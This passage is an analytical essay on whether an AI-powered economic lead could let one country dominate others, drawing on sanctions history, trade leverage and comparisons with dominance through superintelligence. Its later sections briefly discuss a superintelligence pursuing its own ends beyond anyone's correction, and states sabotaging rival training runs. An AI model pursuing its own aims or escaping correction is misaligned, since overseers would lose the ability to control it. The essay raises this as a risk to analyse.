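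Whether the United States and its allies meet the 50 per cent condition depends on the choice between market prices and purchasing power. Davidson puts them at just over half of the world economy at market prices. Adjusting for purchasing power lowers the American share alone by about 10 percentage points, and most of the allies' shares would shrink too, because they are rich countries. The alliance then has no majority, and if size decided who grew fastest, the countries outside it could outgrow it by uniting. Davidson's comparison with the industrial revolution also looks weaker on this measure. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 59 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent at market prices.

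The political scientist Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects to both versions of GDP because they measure gross resources. A country has to feed its people, keep order and defend its borders before it can use anything against a rival, so he subtracts these liabilities from its assets to get its net resources. As a rough substitute he multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which marks down countries that are large but poor. One of his historical cases is nineteenth-century China, which by Maddison's estimates had about a third of world output in 1820, when Britain had about 5 per cent. Britain won the First Opium War some 20 years later.

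Beckley's shortcut puts the United States ahead of China at either set of prices, given the figures above and populations of 340 million and 1.41 billion.

| American figure ÷ Chinese figure | Market prices | Purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Output per head | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Total output × output per head | 9.3 | 2.3 |

At market prices, income per head in the United States is already more than five times China's, which is past Sytsma's threshold, but the United States does not dominate China, which has four times as many people.

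Other indices give different results. The Composite Index of National Capability combines population, steel, energy use and military strength. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* points out that on this index the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the late 1960s and China drew level in 2004. The Soviet result is a good reason to distrust the index, since the Soviet economy was about to stagnate for two decades. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, built a broader measure and projected it under 29 scenarios. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. Given so many measures, it is unsurprising that scholars still dispute whether the world has one leading power, two or several (Lind 2024).

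Beckley's approach seems the most useful of these for a contest over AI, though his shortcut of using GDP per head might not be. In an economy that machines run, growth comes from the output people don't consume. If two countries each produced 100 units and their populations consumed 90 and 50, the second would have five times as much to invest in new machines, despite having the same GDP. GDP per head is higher in rich countries partly because their workers are more productive, but that advantage would disappear if robots did the work everywhere. Measuring the surplus directly would then be better.

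### Why GDP could miss an AI lead

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that GDP is a poor guide to AI's strategic effect. He thought people might lose most of their ability to change how AI turns out before GDP growth sped up at all. An AI system that automated research inside one company, or that was very good at hacking or persuasion, might add almost nothing to national output in its first year.

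The atomic bomb is a reasonable comparison. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1 per cent of one year's American output, and nobody could have seen its importance in the national accounts. Kokotajlo's argument applies mostly to dominance through weapons or superintelligence. A country trying to win by out-producing everyone would have to produce more at some point, and some statistics would show it. But if the change came as fast as he expects, rivals who waited for the GDP figures could easily notice too late.

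GDP also fails as a measure when an economy starts making new things. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell says that real GDP isn't a quantity. He imagines an economy whose only product is horses. Doubling the number of horses would double measured consumption, so with enough horses it could pass any level. Yet no number of horses would give people a life as good as a middle-class American's today, so the two economies can't be placed on one scale. Trammell is concerned with how well people live, but the same problem arises with military strength, since no number of cavalry horses would make up for having no aircraft. If an AI leader could make things its rivals couldn't make at all, a figure such as "five times their output" would be a poor guide to what it could do to them.

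A country's measured share of output depends on prices, even when all countries make the same goods. Suppose the leader makes 10 units of chips and 10 of steel, and the follower makes 1 of chips and 40 of steel. If chips cost ten times as much as steel, the leader has 69 per cent of their combined output. If the price of chips then fell to that of steel, the leader's share would drop to 33 per cent, although neither country had changed what it made. A country that automated chipmaking would tend to lower the price of chips, so its measured share would not fully reflect its success.

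Binder counts physical output because an industrial explosion would upend the prices needed to convert it into GDP. Goods would become extremely cheap once machines made everything, including more machines. He adds that military power, jobs and material abundance all depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs. The American planners who paid for Leontief's input-output tables wanted to know how fast industry could produce arms. Binder thinks a thinly populated state with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous one without it.

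Counting physical output avoids the price problem in his fastest-growth calculation because every industry expands at the same rate, so the weighting of steel against electricity doesn't matter. The problem returns when comparing two countries with different mixes of industry. Early in a boom, machinery would grow much faster than electricity, so a leader could be far ahead in one and behind in the other, and an overall comparison would depend on how much weight each was given.

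A sensible approach is to ask what a particular contest would require. Cronin, in *China May Economically Surpass the United States in the Next Decade* (2026), argues that output matters less than whether a country can turn it into usable power, such as enough industrial capacity to win a long war. In such a war, the figures to compare would be each side's yearly production of drones, shells and interceptors, and how fast each could raise it.

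### Why no fixed number works

The share of world output a country would need depends on which countries oppose it. At market prices, the United States produces one and a half times as much as China and a third as much as the rest of the world combined. It is comfortably ahead if other countries stay neutral or side with it, but far behind if they all oppose it. Britain never faced a united world at its industrial peak, and the United States after 1945 had most of the other industrial countries as allies. A country that looked likely to reach half of world output might well drive its rivals to unite, which would raise the share it needed.

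The share also depends on how little output a defender needs to resist. South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's yearly income at roughly $30 billion, about a thousandth of American output. That gap is ten times wider than RAND's most extreme threshold, yet North Korea has nuclear weapons. Decades of American pressure have not made it give them up, partly because China protects it and its artillery can reach Seoul.

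Whether that would stay true depends on how the cost of a deterrent changes. Even in the 60–40 race under Davidson's equation, the follower's economy triples. If an adequate nuclear force cost the same as it does now, the follower could afford it more easily, and its shrinking share of world output wouldn't matter. The leader would presumably use its extra output to raise that cost, by building missile defences and finding ways to track submarines. If stopping a missile cost ten times as much as building one, a leader with five times its rival's output could stop only half the rival's missiles if both spent the same share of output. A leader with 100 times the output could stop them all while spending a tenth of the share its rival did. So the required gap depends largely on the relative cost of attack and defence, and nobody knows how advanced AI would change it.

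Finally, a given share of world output gives a leader a bigger advantage if a lot of growth is still to come. Suppose a leader has 55 per cent of world output and everyone else acts as a single bloc. If the leader's output doubled only twice before reaching a limit, its share would rise to 65 per cent under Davidson's equation, and to 58 per cent with the weaker acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate. If it doubled ten times, its share would rise to more than 99 per cent under Davidson's equation and to 82 per cent with the weaker acceleration.

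## What economic dominance can compel without force

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance". His RAND model does not show whether the leader could make the follower disarm, change its laws or give up territory.

The leader could compel others without force by withholding goods they depend on, paying them to comply, writing the rules for their trade and finance, or drawing away their capital and skilled people. States have tried all of these, so there is a fair amount of historical evidence. But nobody has tried them with the kind of lead over a major power that Sytsma and Davidson describe.

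### Trade and dependence

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how trade gives a country power. Hirschman wrote it with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind, and he described two effects. Under the supply effect, the country imports and stockpiles what it would need in a conflict, and shifts its purchases towards reliable partners. Under the influence effect, it gains power over partners who would find it hard to do without the trade. Partners are more vulnerable if they gain a lot from the trade, would need a long time to find other buyers and suppliers, and have exporters who will lobby to keep the trade going.

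In 1938 Germany took 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 per cent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Ending this trade would have done severe damage to Bulgaria's economy and little to Germany's. Any large difference in economic size creates the same imbalance. If the leader's economy is 100 times the size of the follower's, trade worth 10 per cent of the follower's output is worth only 0.1 per cent of the leader's.

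In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his earlier book for overlooking how the weaker country might escape its dependence. The weaker country works harder to get free because it cares far more about the relationship than the stronger country, which has many others to think about. An AI leader might not have this weakness, because it could give a weaker country such as Bulgaria as much expert attention as it received in return.

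### Control of hubs

Hirschman looked at trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) looks at networks, such as those that carry payments and data between countries. These networks tend to centralise because new users connect to whichever intermediary already has the most users, and it is hard for them to leave unless everyone else leaves too. A state with legal authority over a dominant intermediary can read the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

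The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, with the internet. The United States and its allies can monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it if they agree to do so. On the internet, the United States can monitor traffic by itself, but it lacks the institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Farrell and Newman conclude that such power is "not simply coterminous with United States market size or military power".

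The sanctions on Iran show how much control of an economic chokepoint can compel. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks and stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. When the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, it imposed penalties that fell mostly on foreign firms. European companies left Iran even though their governments protested, so the pressure worked on America's own allies. Iran responded by enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limits, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Economic pressure had led Iran to compromise when the United States offered something in return, but Iran resisted when the United States demanded much more.

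Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the power that comes from a position in a network as a bargaining advantage. That accurately describes what the United States got from Iran in 2015, which was much less than control.

### Sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, countries that produce more than half of world output at market prices imposed sanctions on it. Their combined output is about 25 times Russia's, or about 11 times after adjusting for purchasing power. According to *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?* (2026), Russia faces more than 27,000 separate sanctions, more than any other country, and nearly 24,000 of them date from after the invasion.

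The sanctions have cost Russia a lot. SAB (2026), a Latvian intelligence agency with an interest in the subject, estimates that Russia has paid about $130 billion extra for sanctioned Western goods since the invasion, or roughly 1.5 per cent of its output each year. Between 2021 and 2025 its exports of iron ore fell by 40 per cent and of iron and steel by 20 per cent. Inflation reached 17.8 per cent in April 2022 and 10.3 per cent in March 2025, according to Bruegel (2025), although rapid lending to companies contributed to the second peak.

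Even so, Russia's economy kept growing. President Putin puts growth at 4.1 per cent in 2023, 4.9 per cent in 2024 and 1 per cent in 2025 (Fakti.bg, *The IMF has lowered its forecast*). In December 2026 he said that unemployment was 2.2 per cent and that growth over four years would exceed 11 per cent, which is about 2.6 per cent a year (Xinhua, *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) now expects growth of only 0.9 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Meduza, *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth*, 2026).

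These figures may be too favourable. Researchers at PeaceRep think that Russia understates inflation and that its economy is probably smaller than in February 2022. GDP also counts a shell fired in Ukraine as output, so it is a poor guide to how well Russians live. In February 2023 Bloomberg forecast that by 2026 Russia would have lost $190 billion of output compared with its pre-war path, but ESCP (2026) warns that it is very difficult to separate the effect of sanctions from those of the war and commodity prices.

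Sanctions had not made Russia end its war by October 2026. The new Russian budget raises defence spending by a third in 2027, to $200 billion, according to ABC Color's *La economía rusa se estanca y es rehén del gasto en defensa* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of Russian output. War in Iran had meanwhile pushed oil prices up by 70 to 95 per cent, and the sanctioning side needed Russian fuel. President Trump agreed with Putin that Russia could resume exporting diesel, up to three million tonnes a month, until April 2027. In ABC Color's view, the deal gives Russia little reason to make peace.

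Russia held out partly because it could trade with others. Countries that together produce more than 30 per cent of world output kept trading with it, according to Fortune (2023). Chatham House's *The ‘Fortress Russia’ economy has adapted well to pressure* (2025) reports that Russia has earned more foreign currency than before the invasion, that penalties for helping it evade sanctions have been weak, and that it has found substitutes for many imports. A leader with 99 per cent of world output would face no outsiders of that size. However, Russia also grows its own food, pumps its own oil and makes most of its own weapons, which would help it against a leader of any size.

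### A cheap input that stopped car factories

China's controls on rare earths worked much better, although its economy is only two thirds the size of America's at market prices. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and robots. According to the US Geological Survey, the United States imported about $170 million worth of their compounds and metals in 2024, which is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of its output. But China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets.

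In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week. In the deal that followed, the United States lifted new restrictions on exports of chip-design software, aircraft parts and ethane, and China began granting licences. In October China announced much wider controls that covered products made abroad with its materials. After Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, the two governments met at the end of the month. China suspended the new rules for a year, while the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries.

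China won real but limited concessions, mostly the removal of measures the United States had only just imposed. It did not get the most advanced American chips or any change in policy on Taiwan.

An input's price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, which may be very little when supplies are plentiful, and not how much production would stop if the input disappeared. A motor is worth almost nothing without its magnet, so a shortage of a few dollars' worth of magnets can stop a car from being built. Charles Jones's weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, have the same property. Such inputs barely count in national output, which is added up at market prices. Farrell and Newman's argument applies to rare earth refining, where nearly all the world's ore passes through one country, but not to commodities that many suppliers sell.

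This kind of power usually weakens over time. China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when it supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's imports. Japan then paid for mines and refineries elsewhere, and China's share of those imports fell to around 60 per cent. Since 2025 the American government has bought a stake in a domestic producer and guaranteed it a minimum price, but the producer's new magnet factory will not be ready until about 2028. According to Barry Eichengreen's article on interest.co.nz, countries are now stockpiling rare earths, as Hirschman's supply effect would predict.

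Russia's use of its gas shows the limits of coercing other countries by controlling a scarce input. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports, although its economy was about a tenth the size of the EU's. It then cut deliveries, and European gas prices peaked at more than ten times their earlier level. European governments went on arming Ukraine, and by 2023 Russia's share of the EU's gas imports had fallen to about 15 per cent.

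| Who applied pressure, and to whom | Their output ÷ the target's | What they withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries on Russia, since 2022 | about 25 | Finance, technology, markets | High costs; the war continued |
| Russia on the EU, 2021–22 | about 0.1 | Gas | High costs; Europe kept arming Ukraine |
| China on the United States, 2025 | about 0.67 | Rare earths and magnets | Tariff cut; some new controls lifted |
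| United States on Cuba, since the early 1960s | over 250 | Nearly all trade | The government outlasted 60 years of embargo |
| United States on North Korea, since 1950 | about 1,000 | Nearly all trade and finance | It built nuclear weapons |

In this small and unrepresentative set of cases, the largest output ratios produced no compliance, and the only clear concessions went to the smaller economy, so share of output did not decide these contests. Control of a scarce input is a separate source of power, which a country can have without a large share of world output, or lack despite one. Size matters more for how long the pressure lasts, because a larger economy can usually afford to develop a substitute sooner.

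An AI leader with automated industry would be well placed to replace supplies that a rival cut off. If it could build refineries in months instead of years, China would get much less leverage over it from controlling rare earths. A poorer follower would have much more trouble replacing supplies that the leader cut off.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. Its third edition (2007) covers 174 cases since the First World War and rates 34 per cent as at least partly successful. That share was about 50 per cent when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 20 per cent when it was to stop a military adventure.

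In 1997 Robert Pape disputed an earlier version of this count, accepting only five of the 40 successes it had listed among 115 cases. He thought force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had given in. His test is strict, but it is the right one for whether wealth can compel without force.

Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, because governments that expect to be hurt often concede to the threat alone. Farrell and Newman also point out that most of this research covers countries that close their own markets, not those that control networks everyone uses.

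In an earlier edition, Hufbauer and colleagues noted that in about half of these cases, the country imposing sanctions had an economy more than 100 times the size of the target's. So a 100-fold gap has often not been enough. But these targets usually had another country to turn to, as Cuba had the Soviet Union and North Korea has China. Such protectors would also be weak if one country made almost everything.

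### Paying, setting rules and attracting people

Governments often grant small favours in return for money. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent while it holds a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Between 2016 and 2024, ten governments switched diplomatic relations from Taiwan to China, some of them after offers of loans and investment. But Taiwan has not submitted to China, although China has an economy more than 20 times larger and bought over 40 per cent of Taiwan's exports in 2020. China wants Taiwan to give up its independence, and no Taiwanese government could agree to that and stay in power.

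A leader 100 times as rich as its rival could double the rival's national income by giving it 1 per cent of its own income, or make every member of the rival's government a billionaire for much less. Bribery on this scale has no precedent. It might work on a few officials, but they would be taking a risk, since they would depend on the buyer to protect them after they betrayed their country.

Economic size matters most directly in setting product rules. When the EU tightened its data-protection law in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights to customers worldwide because one set of rules was simpler to run. The EU produces less than a fifth of world output, so a leader that produced most of it could presumably set technical standards for nearly every exporter. But such rules bind only firms that want to sell to the leader, and they can change those firms' products much more easily than their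 governments' conduct.

A country's financial influence can far exceed its share of world output. The dollar is on one side of nearly nine tenths of currency trades, although America produces only a quarter of world output. The dollar's dominance helped sanctioning countries freeze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Russia recovered some of the loss by trapping foreigners' money. According to CSIS's *Down But Not Out*, Russia made Western firms pay dividends and sale proceeds into special accounts inside the country.

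A government can stop capital from leaving, but people are harder to keep. About a million people, or 0.7 per cent of the population, left Russia in the first year of the war in Ukraine, and between 15 and 45 per cent of them have since returned, according to the Belfer Center. Their departure did not stop the war. Sytsma mentions that a richer bloc might increase its lead by attracting migrants whom the poorer bloc needed. This would matter most early on, while engineers still knew things that AI systems didn't. Once machines did nearly all the work, the leader would have little economic reason to want another country's workers.

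Germany is the best historical case for attraction. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government stopped them only by building the Berlin Wall. East Germany joined West Germany less than a year after the wall opened in 1989. West Germany's wealth was not the only cause, since Moscow had also decided not to send troops. The two countries shared a language and, until 1945, a state, so West Germany offered membership to every East German, an offer few leaders would make to the rest of the world.

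### Refusing to trade

A country that can feed, power and defend itself can often refuse to trade and bear the loss. Japan kept almost all foreign trade out for more than two centuries, and opened under threat of force after American warships arrived in 1853. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimate that opening up raised its income by at most 8 or 9 per cent. Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimate that the United States now gains between 2 and 8 per cent of output from trade. North Korea, a far poorer country, closed its border during the pandemic. Its trade with China fell by about 80 per cent in 2020, and the regime survived.

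Suppose trade with the leader adds a share s to the follower's income Y, and that the follower's government would rather lose an amount C than give in. A threat to stop trading works only if

sY > C

A follower has reason to give in to a threat to cut off trade only if it would lose more from the cutoff than from complying. However rich the leader is, refusing to trade can take away only what the trade was worth to the follower. That threat may be enough to win a small tariff dispute, but a government told to disarm or give up power may prefer any possible loss of income.

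A 100-fold economic gap would change how much income a follower loses when trade is cut off. Today's large economies can make most things for themselves, though at higher cost. An AI leader might sell medicines, robots or scientific advice that nobody else could make, and losing these could cost a follower half its income instead of a twentieth. The leader could also afford to compensate other countries for joining an embargo, which would leave the follower with nobody else to buy from. The leader itself would lose little from the embargo, so it could maintain it for decades.

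But the follower would have to become dependent first. A government that feared this could refuse the leader's goods early, before it relied on them much, and accept being poorer as a result. Its citizens might object if they could see the cures they were missing.

The leader would also face a dilemma. Davidson thinks that it could outgrow the world only by keeping its technology at home, but other countries would not come to depend on products they couldn't buy. To gain influence in Hirschman's sense, it would have to sell widely, which would help others catch up. It could try to avoid this by selling the results of AI and keeping the systems that produced them, for example by running foreign factories remotely from its own data centres. It is uncertain whether this would stop the technology from spreading, since customers can learn a good deal from what a system does.

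### Irrelevance and submission

Someone who thinks economic growth can bring dominance might reply that obedience stops mattering once the gap is large enough. If one country made 99 per cent of everything, it would decide what nearly all the world's factories produced, which research anyone did, and probably who used the resources of space. Other governments could refuse all its requests without changing much. Malawi produces about a hundredth of 1 per cent of world output, and the major powers rarely need its agreement. On this view, the leader would have as little need to coerce China as the United States now has to coerce Malawi.

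This is a strong reply, and it fits Davidson's route better than any theory of sanctions does, because the leader only has to keep growing. But it describes a country becoming irrelevant, which for its people is very different from submitting. An irrelevant country does not have to do what the leader wants. It can still make its own laws, raise its own taxes, guard its own borders and teach its children what it likes, and the leader does not care.

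Under Bostrom's definitions, a leader surrounded by irrelevant countries would not be a singleton, because it would not control their taxes or territory. It might still control nearly everything that matters for the long-term future, which is a large part of what worries people about a singleton. But it would be safe only if none of those countries could hurt it.

A country's economic output is a poor guide to how much destruction it can threaten, as North Korea's nuclear weapons show. If advanced technology made terrible weapons such as engineered viruses cheaper, a country with 1 per cent of world output could afford a great many of them. The economic leader would then want inspectors in foreign laboratories and a veto over the work done there, but control over weapons is what governments are least likely to sell.

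The other countries' irrelevance also lasts only while the leader wants nothing they have. An economy that kept growing would eventually run short of land. Unless the leader had moved much of its industry into space by then, it would start to want other countries' deserts, coasts and mines. It could offer enormous sums for them, and many owners would sell. If a government refused, the leader would have to leave it alone or use force.

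## How this differs from dominance through superintelligence

A country that tried to dominate the world through economic growth would need years to do it, and weaker countries with highly destructive weapons could still defy it even then. Some people expect the sole owner of superintelligence to avoid both obstacles, because it might find a way to disarm everyone else long before its industry had grown much.

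### Why intelligence might be enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period he calls the takeoff. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system better, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. While people do the work, effort grows only as fast as the project can hire. Once the system does most of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stayed the same, the system's ability would then grow exponentially.

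Bostrom observed that in past technology races the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He thought a takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

A superintelligence would still have to turn its intelligence into power. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help it do so: improving itself, strategy, persuasion, hacking, invention and making money. He thinks a system that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. He mainly worries that it would use them for its own ends, in which case the advantage would belong to the system rather than to its builders.

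Aschenbrenner makes the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years behind would then be fighting with weapons decades out of date. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

His model is the Gulf War of 1991. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition had no clear advantage in numbers of troops, tanks or artillery, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

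The war is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The coalition had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons produced such lopsided losses only because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its government stayed in power for 12 years after the defeat.

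Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But interceptors need factories as well as designs. In 2025, American industry delivered roughly 600 of its main Patriot interceptor, which stops shorter-range missiles than a nuclear power would fire at another continent. At that rate, building a thousand interceptors for each of 500 missiles would take more than 800 years. So this part of his military argument depends on the same industrial growth as the economic route, and only his examples of hacking and sabotage might work without it.

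Destroying an enemy's forces is also easier than governing its people. Mateusz mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. India could plainly defeat them, but it has little to gain and would have to do something terrible. The example suggests that a leader who cared about the moral cost might be unable to use even an enormous lead, though it is little evidence of what a ruthless state would do. Mateusz also describes an outcome short of dominance, in which the United States could eventually win any war but only with sizable losses.

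### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin by spying and covertly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to discourage states from racing for a monopoly.

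The threat to attack a superintelligence project works only if rivals can tell how close the project is to succeeding. Better algorithms might let a country succeed in data centres that look ordinary, and a state that bombed the wrong ones could start a war for nothing. Still, a frontier AI project has few targets and gives rivals an obvious reason to hurry, unlike an economy with thousands of factories.

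If the deterrent did work, nobody would have superintelligence to themselves. The major powers would have AI of similar quality, so industrial capacity would matter more, and whoever could build the most would have the advantage.

### The routes side by side

| | Exclusive superintelligence | Economic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Days to a few years once AI can improve itself | Several years at Binder's pace; about ten in the typical fast-diverging run of Sytsma's model |
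| Physical capacity | Data centres and power stations, plus factories for any new weapons | Most of the world's machinery, energy and materials |
| Who must cooperate | One project's staff and funders, and probably its government | Thousands of firms and, in a democracy, the voters |
| How a rival could copy it | Steal the model, then find chips to run it | Buy, imitate, hire and spy, one product at a time |
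| How it could fail | Rivals strike first or steal the model, or the system disobeys | The technology spreads, other countries unite, or growth slows |

The biggest difference is how easily a rival could copy the lead. A trained model is a file, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily steal one from an American laboratory. A thief who took an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion at once and, by taking fewer precautions, might reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner also thinks that within a few years better algorithms could help Western laboratories as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and thieves could take the algorithms too. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks move at human speed is not very reassuring here, because a spy would need to succeed only once. Nobody can steal a country's factories that way. An economic lead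 would leak constantly through sales and hiring, but it would take years to disappear.

Dominance through superintelligence may also require a lot of physical capacity, which narrows the difference between the two routes. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the average output of all American power stations. He also says that China built roughly as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country that is bad at building things might therefore lose the race to superintelligence for the same reason it would lose an industrial race.

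Disobedient AI would spoil either plan. In an economy run by AI of about human ability, faulty systems could be found and replaced, much as firms deal with bad employees. But a superintelligence that pursued its own aims might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Whether the economic route is separate at all

One reason to think the economic and superintelligence routes would merge is that an intelligence explosion would probably come first, as Davidson and Hadshar argued for Forethought. AI currently improves faster than robotics, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to Forethought. By the time robots could run whole factories, the AI directing them might be far beyond human ability.

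In that case, the country with the best AI would also have the best inventions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Economic dominance would then be a slow consequence of superintelligence, and a rival who waited for it to appear would have acted too late. Davidson has moved towards this view. According to Forethought, he added a note to his discussion of whether a single company could outgrow the world, saying that the right starting point is the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, not AGI.

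Binder's calculation is the best evidence that the economic route could be separate from superintelligence. In it, AI does the work of people but invents nothing, and output still doubles roughly every year, as he explained to Moorhouse. In Sytsma's simulations, about 4 per cent of the 100-fold gaps arose without self-reinforcing AI progress. On Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast in January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill went further, claiming that the case for recursive self-improvement is better for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a second robot factory doubles the capacity to build robot factories without any new ideas, while software improves only through new ideas, which get harder to find.

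Tamay Besiroglu goes further and doubts that intelligence should be singled out. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered enormously, but so did many other changes at the time. If he is right, other things would hold back a country that led only in intelligence.

These arguments show that fast growth doesn't need superintelligence, but not that one country would get far ahead without it. Suppose two equal economies could both double every year once they had AI that replaced workers. The leader would have to keep that AI to itself for 2.3 years to become five times as large as its rival, and for 6.6 years to become 100 times as large. A ten-month lead, about what the United States has over China now, would make the leader's economy 1.8 times as large. AI that merely matches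 workers would also presumably be easier for a rival to reproduce than superintelligence, so a lead of several years seems unlikely. Growth without superintelligence could still make one country dominant, but it would more probably give that country a clear lead short of dominance.

### Twice the output and 30 years of technology

A strong economic lead might be enough for dominance if a larger economy could buy better technology. In the same Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

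Simple arithmetic gives the same number. Suppose a country's technology depends on all the research it has ever done, and that research takes a constant share of output. Output has doubled about every 30 years, so the total of past research has too. A country with twice its rival's total is where the rival would be 30 years later at that pace. In general,

lead in years = 30 × log₂(leader's total research ÷ rival's total research)

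Applied to real countries, with output standing in for research, the formula gives answers that are plainly wrong.

| Countries | Ratio of output | Lead by the formula | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain today | 8 | 90 years | They use largely the same technology |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | 2.8 | 45 years | The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 |
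| United States and China today, at market prices | 1.5 | 18 years | China is about ten months behind in AI |

The main reason is that countries learn from one another. Suppose each side learned a quarter of what the other discovered, and neither repeated the other's work. A two-to-one ratio of discoveries would fall to 2.25 to 1.5, and the lead would shrink from 30 years to about 18. If each learned half, the lead would be less than ten years. A smaller country can also concentrate its research on weapons, as the Soviet Union did.

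The 30-year figure is uncertain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or more than 4 per cent a year, which is faster than output has grown. If research effort doubles every 16 years, doing twice as much research gives a lead of only 16 years.

A leader would also need time to do the research. If two countries began with equal knowledge and one then did twice as much research as the other, that country would need 30 years at today's growth rates to build a lead worth about 18 years of progress. If both economies doubled every year, it would need five years to build the same lead, because new research would soon outweigh everything done before. Accelerating growth therefore makes the suggestion plausible.

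But acceleration also shortens the lead in calendar time. Once the leader had done twice as much research as its rival, the rival would need one more doubling to know the same things, which would take about a year. The leader would have roughly that long to use any particular weapon before its rival could build one too.

Even a real 30-year gap might not be enough against a nuclear power. The United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, first deployed in 1970, and they are still dangerous despite their age. Davidson and MacAskill's suggestion works better for wars between conventional forces, or if the extra research produced a defence against missiles.

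A broad technological lead could still change the balance of power through technologies not designed as weapons. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI mentions the marine chronometer, which was invented for commercial navigation but let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine later extended European power further.

### The view that advantage comes slowly

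The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power through wide use across an economy, over several decades. He doubts that inventing a technology first decides who gains most from it. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States had a broader base of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely.

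Ding's cases fit the economic route better than the superintelligence route, since the countries that used a technology most widely came out ahead. But none of those countries came close to dominating the world, and their rivals remained major powers.

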